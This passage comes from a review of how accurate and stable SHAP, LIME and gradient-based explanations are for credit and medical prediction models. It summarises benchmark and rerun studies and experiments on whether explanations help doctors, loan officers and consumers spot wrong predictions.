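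Plain gradients generally scored highest. They also took the least computation and were the most consistent from case to case. All four methods did better when the network predicted better, and predictions got worse with more irrelevant inputs or more label noise.

The differences can be large in an audio version of the test, where networks had to recognise a spoken command in a ten-channel recording. One channel held the speech and the other nine held random noise. An explanation that spread its scores evenly over the channels would get 0.1.

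| Network | Accuracy | Plain gradients | DeepLIFT | Feature ablation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 81% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| LSTM | 74% | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Simple recurrent | 67% | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Transformer | 23% | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The least accurate network had the worst explanations, but otherwise accuracy is only loosely related to explanation quality. The convolutional network predicted best, but its DeepLIFT score was half the LSTM's.

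The researchers conclude that plain gradients are almost always the best method, which overstates their results on images. In those tests, networks had to recognise a small picture pasted onto a photograph of flowers. When the picture was always in the centre, feature ablation beat plain gradients for five of the six networks that learned the task. When the position varied, plain gradients won for all six. A credit file is more like the test with a fixed position, since income is always in the same column. But ablation removed whole patches of pixels at a time, which may have given it an advantage it wouldn't have on a credit file.

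*ChaosMining* leaves out SHAP and LIME, and it covers only neural networks, although tree-based models are common in credit. Its default outcome has almost no noise. If the 0.01 is a standard deviation, the signal-to-noise ratio for the squared-number example is 20,000, compared with about 0.004 for monthly stock returns. The default setting therefore tests whether a method can ignore irrelevant inputs, but not whether it works when the outcome is noisy.

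The researchers also tested attributions on real data, with 369 inputs for predicting the satisfaction of Santander bank customers. They trained a network, dropped the half of the inputs with the lowest attributions, and repeated this until about three were left. The chosen inputs predicted satisfaction better than those chosen with a linear model. But an ordinary decision tree chose inputs that were about as good, and better when very few remained. A bank might not need a neural network and an attribution method, at least for this task.

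### How often do SHAP and LIME get the direction and ranking right?

Wang and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on 81 artificial datasets of 5,000 cases each. They varied the number of inputs, the correlation between two of them, and the number of squared terms and interactions in the true formula. For each dataset, they tried several kinds of model and used the two methods to explain the most accurate one.

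They scored each method on direction by changing one input, keeping the others fixed, and checking whether the explanation implied the same direction of change as the true formula. Random guessing would score about 0.5. They also compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

Average scores were high, and SHAP did better than LIME on direction. But in the worst datasets, LIME's direction score fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. SHAP's ranking score also fell to about 0.5 in its worst cases. With five inputs, a ranking score of 0.5 could mean that the first and third inputs are swapped, and the fourth and fifth are too.

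Attributions were more likely to fail when the model was less accurate or its inputs were correlated. When Wang and colleagues compared better and worse models of the same data, SHAP's direction score rose by about 0.10 for each extra five percentage points of accuracy. Correlation between inputs mattered more than any other property of the data they varied.

The third was disagreement between good models. For each dataset, the researchers took ten models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. In one dataset, SHAP ranked the same input first for one model and eleventh out of 20 for another. When the ten rankings agreed, they were usually closer to the truth:

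| Type of agreement between the models | Correlation with SHAP's ranking score | Correlation with SHAP's direction score |
|---|---|---|
| Their SHAP rankings agree | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Their predictions agree | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Comparing rankings is therefore a good way to spot an unreliable ranking but a much weaker way to spot a wrong direction. It is less certain that averaging the ten models' explanations helps, because Wang and colleagues write that it improved SHAP's direction score but report a significant fall in their appendix.

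Some of the failures may have been unavoidable. In a third of the datasets, one of the two related inputs was an exact copy of the other, so no method could have told their effects apart. Real credit files are more likely to contain many pairs of moderately correlated inputs.

The experiment also provides little evidence about noisy outcomes. Wang and colleagues kept the noise fixed, at a level that implies a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 330 even in their simplest datasets. They got less accurate models by changing the settings and the amount of training data. They conclude that explanations of an inaccurate model can't match the truth, but this doesn't follow when the outcome is unpredictable. A lender's model that puts every customer in the correct risk group has learned the true relationship, even if its R² is under 3%.

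### What happens with simulated credit data?

In *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions* (2022), the Bank of Spain economists Alonso and Carbó generated 250 datasets that more closely resembled real lending. Each had 50,000 to 150,000 loans, 45 to 100 inputs, and a default rate of 3% to 7%. They controlled each input's importance by varying how much its values overlapped between defaulters and other borrowers, adding random noise to some values, shuffling others between borrowers, and deleting others.

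XGBoost had an average AUC of 0.88 on these datasets, and a neural network had 0.83. Zhao and Cochran's conventional model had 0.865 on real credit bureau data, so the simulated defaults were about as predictable as real ones.

SHAP ranked the inputs more accurately than permutation importance did, especially for XGBoost, but the results varied considerably between datasets and models. The same economists give an example in a policy brief, *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?* (2022). XGBoost had an AUC of 0.95 on 100,000 loans with 40 inputs. SHAP correctly ranked the most important input first, but put the second in third place and the third in eighth. If the lender had used SHAP to list the model's five most important inputs for a supervisor, it would have left out the third most important.

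Alonso and Carbó call the accuracy of both methods reasonably high given the difficulty of the task. However, the inputs in the 250 datasets were almost uncorrelated, which makes the task easier. Alonso and Carbó acknowledge that inputs in real credit data may be more correlated.

Alonso and Carbó's "true" ranking is also questionable. They added up the four percentages for each input and ranked the inputs with the lowest totals as most important. Suppose one input has complete overlap and no other faults. Its total is only 1, even though it can't distinguish defaulters from anyone else. A second input has no overlap, but half its values are noisy, half are shuffled and half are missing. Its total is 1.5, so it ranks lower, even though it is clearly more useful. They kept the overlap between 40% and 90%, so their data included no case this extreme. Still, when SHAP disagrees with their ranking,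 it isn't always clear which one is wrong.

### Can attributions separate causes from proxies?

*Causal Pitfalls of Feature Attributions in Financial Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses simulated data on asset pricing, credit and fraud. In each scenario, two inputs cause the outcome, and two or three others are merely associated with it. In the credit data, some inputs are linked to default only through background economic conditions. In the fraud data, the non-causal inputs are consequences of fraud, such as the bank locking the account.

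The main score is the share of a method's top two inputs that are real causes. These are the results for XGBoost, with the score that random guessing would get on average:

| Scenario | XGBoost's built-in importance | SHAP | Three gradient methods | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset pricing | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Credit | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fraud | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

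The gradient methods did no better than guessing because they don't work on tree-based models such as XGBoost, so their poor scores aren't evidence against using them on neural networks. All three also had identical scores, though they normally give different answers.

XGBoost's built-in importance, which measures how much each input helped reduce errors during training, scored slightly higher than SHAP. This is weak evidence that the built-in measure is better, because it gives one ranking per model and its perfect score is based on only three rankings, whereas SHAP's scores appear to be averages over many individual cases. The experiment also used only one random seed.

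The simulated markets were also extremely predictable. XGBoost explained 95% of the variation in returns, which implies a signal-to-noise ratio of about 21, roughly 5,000 times that of monthly stock returns. With so little noise, a model can easily learn that a cause predicts better than its proxy. Even so, the consequences of fraud received about a quarter of the total SHAP attribution, so an investigator who interpreted the scores causally would think that locking accounts contributes to fraud.

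### Why do the studies disagree about the best method?

The table compares these experiments with two others. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) includes a test with random noise added to synthetic data. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five methods on a benchmark with known answers.

| Study | What made the task hard | Methods | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
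| *ChaosMining* | Mainly irrelevant inputs | Four neural-network methods | Real inputs among the top-ranked | Plain gradients usually best |
| Wang and colleagues | Correlation and complex formulas, with fixed low noise | SHAP, LIME | Direction and ranking | Good on average, poor in the worst cases |
| Alonso and Carbó | Noisy, shuffled and missing input values | SHAP, permutation importance | Ranking | SHAP better |
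| *Causal Pitfalls of Feature Attributions in Financial Machine Learning Models* | Proxies and consequences | SHAP, built-in importance, gradient methods | Causes among the top two | Built-in importance and SHAP best |
| *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* | Noise added to the data | Six, including several versions of SHAP | Robustness scores | Shapley value sampling best |
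| Alkhonini and Fkih | Correlation and number of inputs | Five, including LIME and Shapley-based methods | Match with known explanations | MAPLE better than Shapley-based methods under high correlation |

Results differ between studies partly because the studies test different models. Gradient methods can rank first in a study of neural networks and last in a study of tree-based models.

The methods also measure different things. Suppose a neural network gives debt a weight of 1 and an irrelevant input a weight of 0.05, and both inputs have an average of zero. An applicant has a value of 0.05 for debt and 2 for the irrelevant input. Plain gradients compare only the weights, so they rank debt first. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero multiply each weight by the applicant's value, giving 0.05 for debt and 0.1 for the irrelevant input, so they rank the irrelevant input first. SHAP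 would do the same if it used the average as its reference point.

Both answers are faithful to the model. Debt has a larger effect on the network's predictions in general, but it did less to move this applicant's prediction away from the average. *ChaosMining* scores methods on finding the inputs that matter in general, which probably helps explain why plain gradients did so well. A lender writing an adverse action notice needs to know what counted against one applicant, so the method that scored best on the benchmark could be the wrong choice.

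Researchers also define the right answer differently. Wang and colleagues applied SHAP to the true formula and used the result as the correct ranking for SHAP, then did the same with LIME. Their ranking scores therefore measure how far errors in the fitted model distort an explanation, but can't detect a flaw in SHAP itself. Alonso and Carbó used their own ranking, so a low score could come from a flaw in the model, SHAP or the ranking.

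Results also depend on how Shapley values are approximated. In *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, one approximation, Shapley value sampling, scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on one measure, depending on the network, while another, Kernel SHAP, scored 0.00 every time. The scores appear to be scaled so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that Kernel SHAP was useless. But a study that tests only one of the two can't establish how well SHAP works in general.

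Alkhonini and Fkih found that correlation between inputs affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. Under high correlation, MAPLE did better than the Shapley-based methods. MAPLE resembles LIME but uses real training cases as neighbours instead of artificial ones. LIME's explanations worsened most as the number of inputs grew. Alkhonini and Fkih also recommend repeating the tests with several random seeds. The finance study used only one, which is a good reason to distrust small differences in its results.

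### How far do the results carry over to noisy fields?

A poor result on artificial data is more informative than a good one. If a method misranks inputs when they are independent and the outcome is nearly noiseless, it is unlikely to do better with more noise. A method that succeeds under those conditions could still fail on real data.

A calculation shows how much the outcome noise could matter. Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression to 8,000 training cases, as many as in *ChaosMining*, with the same 100 irrelevant inputs. Ten other inputs contribute equally to the outcome, and all the inputs are independent. The table shows how many of the ten would be among the top ten in an average SHAP ranking:

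| Highest achievable R² | Training cases | Real inputs in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,000 | Almost always 10 |
| 1% | 8,000 | About 7 |
| 0.4% | 8,000 | 4 or 5 |
| 1% | 1,000 | About 2 |

With a large dataset, SHAP can therefore find the real inputs even when 95% of the variation is unpredictable. At the noise level of monthly stock returns, about half of the top ten inputs SHAP ranks would be irrelevant. Correlated inputs would make the ranking worse, but a few strong inputs would be easier to find than ten weak ones.

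Hospital data pose problems that none of these experiments simulates. Alonso and Carbó deleted values without regard to why a value might be missing. In a patient's record, a blood test may be missing because the doctor saw no need for one, so the gap can be evidence about the patient's health. A realistic simulation would also have to include the effects of treatment, such as the intensive care that made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data. A simulation without that care couldn't test whether an explanation would mislead a doctor about asthma.

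## Do explanations of credit and patient models stay the same when they are computed again?

On real data, researchers have no correct explanation to check against, but they can compute an explanation again and compare the two results. An explanation that stays the same may still be wrong, because a method can repeat the same error every time. But if a lender's list of reasons changes when nothing about the applicant has changed, the applicant can't rely much on any one list. In most of the experiments below, the top-ranked input was fairly stable, but the inputs ranked just below it were not. On one large credit dataset, even the top input often changed.

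### How much does SHAP change between runs?

For a given model, applicant and reference group, the Shapley formula gives only one set of scores. But the software often samples the sets of inputs and fills in missing values from a random selection of people, so the scores can differ slightly between runs.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured whether explanations stay the same when they are computed again, using credit, income and medical data. They use "explanation multiplicity" to mean that the same decision has several valid but substantively different explanations. To separate its causes, they ran SHAP five times on the same trained model and also compared models retrained with different random seeds.

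These are the results of rerunning SHAP on one model, a neural network called FT-Transformer, with 100 randomly chosen reference people each time:

| Dataset | Cases explained | Two runs have different top inputs | Two runs have different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 6% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 43% | 49% |

US rejection letters often give four reasons. On German Credit, the set of four highest-scoring inputs differed between two runs 36% of the time, averaged over four ways of choosing the reference people. If a lender took its reasons directly from those inputs, computing the scores again would change the reasons for more than a third of applicants.

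One German Credit applicant, to whom the network gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk, had a different top three in every run:

| Input | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
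| Loan duration | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing loans | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

This case shows that the explanation of a confident prediction can be unstable, but it is extreme. For the median applicant in the same data, three inputs each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations of confident predictions were sometimes less stable than those of uncertain ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this happens when several inputs have small, nearly equal scores, so a slight change can reorder them.

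A bank could easily miss that the lists had changed, because the scores moved only a little. When the researchers measured the overall distance between two sets of scores, almost no pair of runs differed by more than their benchmark for random variation.

Explanations were less consistent for patient records with many inputs. For models of heart rhythm disorders trained on data with 420 patients and 278 inputs, the top input differed between two runs 34% to 38% of the time, and the top three differed about 80% of the time.

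These rates don't apply directly to every lender. The top three inputs changed most often for the neural network on the credit and diabetes data, and the researchers used general-purpose versions of SHAP for all their models. A lender with a tree-based model can use the version of SHAP designed for trees, which doesn't need to sample sets of inputs but may still use a random reference group.

LIME varies too, because it generates its artificial cases at random. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), which includes an application to credit risk, warns that repeating the method under the same conditions can give different results. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) adds that even the sign of a coefficient can change.

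Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, reran LIME and SHAP on the same 120 people. LIME's score for age, as a share of the total attribution, changed five times as much between runs as SHAP's. The two methods had different computing budgets, so the comparison applies only to those settings.

### Does the reference population matter?

A larger reference group usually makes SHAP more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the group from 100 to 1,600 people reduced the share of comparisons in which the top three inputs differed from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, the changes almost disappeared when Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training patients. On German Credit, the top three for the neural networks still differed in 9% to 13% of comparisons with all 790 training applicants, because SHAP tried only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible sets of inputs.

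Another common approach is to summarise the population with a small number of typical profiles. This made SHAP explanations much more consistent, but no closer to those computed from the whole population. For a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed from those in the full-population explanation in 89% of comparisons when SHAP used 100 typical profiles, and in 6% when it used 100 randomly chosen people.

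The researchers do not call the 89% an error rate, because changing the reference group changes the question. Still, a lender that wants to compare an applicant with its actual borrowers would get a repeatable answer to a different question. In the scorecard example, too, an applicant's main reason depended on the comparison group.

A version of SHAP that preserves the correlations between inputs can also give different explanations when it is run again. On the diabetes data, two of its runs had the same top three inputs 84% of the time, compared with 77% for ordinary SHAP. The two versions used different settings, so the small gap may not come from the treatment of correlations.

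### What if someone prepares the data differently?

Analysts often replace exact values with bands, such as ages 17 to 41. Patel tested whether this changes the explanations of a random forest that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel gave the same model the midpoint of an age band instead of the person's exact age, using three, five or ten bands, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people.

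In all six versions, SHAP's score for age changed more than it did between ordinary reruns. The typical change was 2.4 to 59 times as large, depending on the version. With three bands of equal width, the change was about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder inputs in the middle of the ranking.

The top of the list was much more stable. In every version, the typical person had the same top three inputs as before, and the median rank correlation between the old and new lists was at least 0.979, where 1 means no change. This is good evidence that the main reasons can stay the same when a routine choice about data preparation changes. Patel slightly overstates the result in concluding that the top of the ranking never moves, because these figures are medians and some people's lists could have changed.

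The result also seems to conflict with the unstable lists on German Credit. One likely reason is that Patel appears to have kept the same 40 reference people in every run, while Hwang and colleagues drew new ones. Patel also banded only one of 12 inputs. Banding several, or the most important one, might have more effect.

The changes in age scores weren't necessarily faults in SHAP. With three equal bands, the model treated everyone under about 41 as if they were 29, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. The predicted class changed for at most 6% of people, so a bank that checked only the model's decisions would have seen little sign that the scores had changed.

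LIME's score for age changed by more than its run-to-run variation in only two of the six versions. LIME's greater noise makes a real change harder to detect, so this doesn't mean LIME is more robust.

### Does retraining the model change the reasons?

Lenders and hospitals retrain their models from time to time, and a new random seed can produce a different model even on the same data. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) propose a reason this affects the boosted trees common in credit.

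Boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose debt and spending carry almost the same information, and the first tree uses debt. That tree removes much of the signal the two inputs share, but debt still predicts the remaining errors slightly better, so later trees tend to split on it again. With another random seed, the first tree might use spending instead. The two models would make similar predictions, but SHAP would rank their inputs differently.

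The largest effect was on a breast cancer dataset with 30 tumour measurements. Many of these describe nearly the same thing, such as the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, and 21 pairs had correlations above 0.9. The researchers repeated the usual workflow 50 times on the same training data, each time choosing the best of 30 boosted models. The resulting SHAP rankings had an average pairwise rank correlation of only 0.38. Averaging the SHAP scores of many independently trained models raised it to between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on how they chose the models.

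On California housing data, where the correlations were milder, the figure was 0.97 even without averaging. Retraining therefore doesn't always change the ranking much.

Rankings can also be highly correlated overall but differ at the top. In simulated data with groups of highly correlated inputs, rankings from single models had an average correlation of 0.96, but the overlap between their top fives was about 0.55. The overlap matters more to an applicant who is given four reasons, because the letter lists only the top-ranked inputs.

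The same simulation shows why averaging models may help less in noisy fields. For single models, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in importance scores, and the choice of data sample for 38%. Averaging cut the model's share to 16% and raised the data sample's share to 74%. The simulated outcome was very predictable, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 31. With noisier outcomes, the data sample would probably matter more, and averaging models trained on the same borrowers can't remove the chance patterns they all learned.

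Some kinds of model have more stable explanations than others. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scores LIME's stability on German Credit at 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, a boosting method. This fits the account of boosting above, because a random forest trains its trees independently. But on the housing data, the random forest with the most stable SHAP ranking also had the least accurate predictions.

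On German Credit and the diabetes data, which have only a few hundred training cases each, Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model generally changed explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. On the two datasets with more than 30,000 training cases, rerunning SHAP had the larger effect. Equally good models can differ more when the sample is small, though the comparison doesn't prove that sample size was the cause.

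### Are explanations less stable when the outcome is rare?

Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, tested the stability of SHAP and LIME explanations on UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020. They created datasets with progressively smaller shares of defaults, and both methods' explanations became less stable as the share fell. Two public credit datasets gave similar results.

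This agrees with the earlier calculation for rare defaults, though the mortgage result doesn't show whether the main problem is the low proportion of defaults or their small number. Give Me Some Credit had the least stable top inputs of the credit datasets above. Only 6.7% of its borrowers fell seriously behind, but it also differs from German Credit in other ways.

Some lenders train models to give more weight to expensive mistakes, such as approving a large loan that defaults. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations* (2025) tested such models on four public credit datasets and found that they reduced costs but had less stable SHAP and LIME explanations, especially when defaults were rare. A lender using such a model could therefore make better lending decisions but give less reliable reasons in its rejection letters.

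Medical samples can be much smaller. Atanasescu, Grigorean and colleagues (2026), in *Melanoma Intelligence*, used SHAP to explain a model of whether melanoma had spread to the lymph nodes. They had 72 patients with known results, 22 of whom had cancer in the nodes. To test the explanation, they drew 1,000 random resamples of the patients and recorded how often each input made the top three:

| Input | Share of total SHAP attribution | Resamples in the top three |
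|---|---|---|
| Index of tumour aggressiveness | 36% | 100% |
| Mismatch between tumour and blood indices | 18% | 52% |
| Age | 14% | 60% |
| Index of blood tests | 12% | 74% |

The tumour index ranked first in every resample, so even a very small sample can be enough to identify one dominant input. It did have an advantage, because the researchers had weighted its eight components to predict lymph-node spread in these same patients. The mismatch score came second in the full sample but made the top three in only about half of the resamples, less often than age or the blood index.

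Adding the blood index and the mismatch score to the tumour index didn't improve predictions. The AUC went from 0.889 to 0.879, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet SHAP gave these two inputs 30% of the total attribution. That share may accurately describe how the model uses them, but it is poor evidence that they help predict whether melanoma has spread. Atanasescu and colleagues advise more caution about the inputs ranked below the tumour index.

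### Do different tools give the same reasons?

Explanation methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, which researchers call the "disagreement problem". Summarizing earlier work, Patel notes that practitioners tend to settle these conflicts with improvised rules.

In the most realistic test on loan data, FinRegLab and the Stanford professors Blattner and Spiess (2023, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*) asked seven technology companies to explain the same credit models, and added several open-source tools to the comparison. The models included logistic regression, XGBoost and neural networks, trained on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The researchers checked whether each tool identified inputs that affected the model's predictions, and whether different tools identified the same inputs.

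Some tools did find relevant information for rejection letters, fair-lending checks and model risk management. But no tool was best for all three purposes, or for every task within them. Blattner and Spiess conclude that how lenders and vendors choose, set up and monitor a tool matters. Lenders therefore have a reason to test a tool on the job they need it for, since a tool that does well on fair-lending checks may not pick the right reasons for a rejection letter.

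Agreement between methods can also be misleading, because both may reflect the same accidents in the sample. In the melanoma study, a separate random forest ranked the seven inputs from the SHAP analysis in the same order. But both analyses used the same patients, and the resamples showed that the order below first place was unstable.

A model's owner can also influence its explanations deliberately, so a consistent set of reasons isn't proof of good faith.

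### What do changing reasons mean for a rejected applicant?

Suppose an applicant gets two letters, each with four reasons, and the lists differ. What the applicant can conclude depends on why they changed:

| What changed | Could both lists be faithful to the model? | What it means for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws in SHAP, with the same reference population | Only if the scores are tied | A factor missing from the letter may count more than one that is on it |
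| Reference population | Yes, because each list makes a different comparison | The reasons mean little without knowing who the comparison group was |
| Data preparation | Yes, because the model received different values | A reason may depend on which side of a band's edge the applicant falls |
| Retrained model | Yes, because each list describes a different model | Fixing a listed problem may help less with the next model |
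| Explanation method | Yes, if the methods measure different things | The reasons partly reflect the lender's choice of tool |

The lender can reduce some of these changes by grouping inputs into reason codes. If debt and spending swap places after retraining but share a code, the letter stays the same. The German Credit applicant's savings and checking account could share one code, and the loan's amount and duration another. Those two codes would probably appear in every letter, but credit history or existing loans could still drop out, because each fell to 11th place in at least one run.

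A lender could also fix the random seed, so that rerunning SHAP always produced the same letter. This would make its records consistent, but only by repeating one random draw. If the applicant's file wrongly showed a missed payment, and that draw put credit history in 11th place, the letter would omit credit history every time and the applicant would have no reason to check it.

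## Do explanations help people notice a wrong prediction or change an outcome?

Unstable reasons would do less harm if people could tell a good explanation from a bad one, or at least use explanations to catch wrong predictions. In experiments, explanations have sometimes helped doctors and loan officers, but often they made no clear difference, and in some cases they made people more willing to accept wrong predictions. The reasons for a rejection also don't show loan applicants how to get approved.

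In a noisy field, many wrong predictions involve no mistake that anyone could notice. If a model correctly gives each of 100 borrowers a 10% risk of default, about ten will default, and the explanations of their scores will look much like those of the other 90. An explanation can help only if something is wrong with the model or its data, or if the reader has information the model lacks.

### Can doctors spot a biased model?

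*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, which involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians saw test results and chest X-rays from patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI and six with an AI prediction, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

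One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model relied on. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points:

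| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps therefore recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Even a 7.2-point benefit would leave more than a third of the loss.

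A doctor can't tell from a bright patch over a bone on a heatmap that the model is reacting to age, but could tell from a SHAP chart with "age 84" at the top. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

### What have later medical studies added?

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations were more likely to do harm when the AI was wrong, because they persuaded clinicians to accept its advice.

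Few of the 45 studies examined tasks similar to risk prediction. Most concerned diagnosis and used images or video, and only two took place in real clinical settings.

Some positive results can't show that explanations help people notice errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the study included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made participants follow the advice more often would have improved their accuracy. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* is more promising. In that study, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, they moved towards the right answer after seeing the explanation of the AI's mistake.

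An experiment on insulin doses is closer to the risk scores that hospitals compute from patient records. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose doses for 40 cases and compared their choices with those of three specialists. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose, and 0.89 when the clinicians also saw a Shapley-based explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and practice may account for some of it, because the clinicians had seen the same cases before. Their confidence rose from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10.

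In ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with false ones, made by shuffling the scores among the inputs. The benefit of the AI shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. Some doctors were evidently reading the explanations but couldn't reliably recognise the false ones.

The genuine explanations have a weakness too, because He and colleagues added medical rules to the score calculation to make the explanations agree with accepted practice. In one case, the original explanation gave a rise in blood sugar after a cut in insulin as a reason for a lower dose. The rules changed this to a reason for a higher dose, but they didn't change the model that recommended the dose. If the model had learned the wrong response, the corrected explanation would hide the error. Similar rules could have removed asthma's protective effect from the pneumonia model's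 explanation while the model went on using it.

Doctors may still prefer such explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of heart specialists and other clinicians, one participant approved of a SHAP chart because its top factor "matches what I would have guessed". Another said they didn't know what a SHAP value was.

### Do explanations help loan officers?

The evidence from professional lenders is more encouraging. In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) showed some loan officers, but not others, the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says the officers who saw the factors didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases in which to disagree. They tended to do so when the factors seemed to contradict each other.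 As a result, the lender turned away fewer good borrowers without significantly increasing the number of approved loans that went bad. Officers who overrode the algorithm too often made decisions worse.

*1 + 1 > 2?* describes a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Loan officers who had both explanations and a large amount of information about the borrower significantly reduced the default rate compared with the algorithm alone. Those who had only one of the two did not improve on the algorithm's decisions. The officers seem to have needed facts of their own to compare with the algorithm's reasons.

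People without lending experience may benefit less. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed 62.0% of incorrect loan recommendations with no explanation, 62.5% when they saw which features mattered, and 70.9% when the explanation was a predicted outcome.

### Can consumers spot a wrong credit decision?

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports an experiment with 8,860 adults. Each judged five imaginary credit decisions, three of them wrongful rejections. One group saw all the data available to the algorithm. Other groups saw which inputs the algorithm used, how important they were and, in some cases, the exact decision rule.

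| | All available data | Inputs used and their importance | Data, importance and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted false data about the applicant | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Spotted reliance on a single input | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Spotted that the algorithm ignored a relevant input | 51% | 40% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% |

People given more detail about the algorithm's logic became more confident but worse at noticing flaws in it. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants may have checked whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule was sensible. A list of the inputs a model used also doesn't draw attention to the ones it ignored.

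Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so the results can compare kinds of explanation but can't show whether any of them is better than none. The right answers are also debatable. One "wrongful" rejection concerned an applicant with a debt collection record, an income of £180,000 and low credit use. Belton and colleagues counted the rejection as wrong because they predicted that the applicant would keep up with payments, but a participant could reasonably have disagreed. The result for false data is more convincing, because participants could check the data directly. It supports using rejection letters to help people correct their records.

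### Does the top reason show an applicant what to change?

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a predicted default risk of 15% or less. Its model adds up separate effects, and its average approved applicant has a risk of 8%. A rejected applicant has a risk of 17%, and SHAP divides the 9-point difference like this:

| Reason | Applicant | Average approved applicant | SHAP value | Change that would be enough on its own |
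|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the last two years | 2 | 0 | 5 points | One fewer missed payment |
| Share of card limit used | 65% | 40% | 2.5 points | 45%, by paying off £2,000 |
| Amount requested | £12,000 | £9,000 | 1.5 points | £8,000 |

The missed payments come first on the list, but she can't undo them. Her easiest option may be the last item, asking for £4,000 less. This would lower her risk by 2 points, even though the amount requested has a SHAP value of only 1.5, because she can ask for less than the average borrower does.

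Real data show the same mismatch. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) analysed 614 home loan applications. Credit history was the most important input to the model, but it wasn't among the top five when 20 researchers judged which inputs people could act on.

Sometimes the list also hides the item an applicant most needs to see. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a model on 32,581 loan applications, and SHAP ranked a previous default 16th of 17 inputs. The model relied on the loan's grade, which already reflected the applicant's credit history. A letter that gave "loan grade" as a reason would be faithful to the model, but an applicant whose file wrongly listed a default might not realise that she should dispute it.

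### How long does counterfactual advice last?

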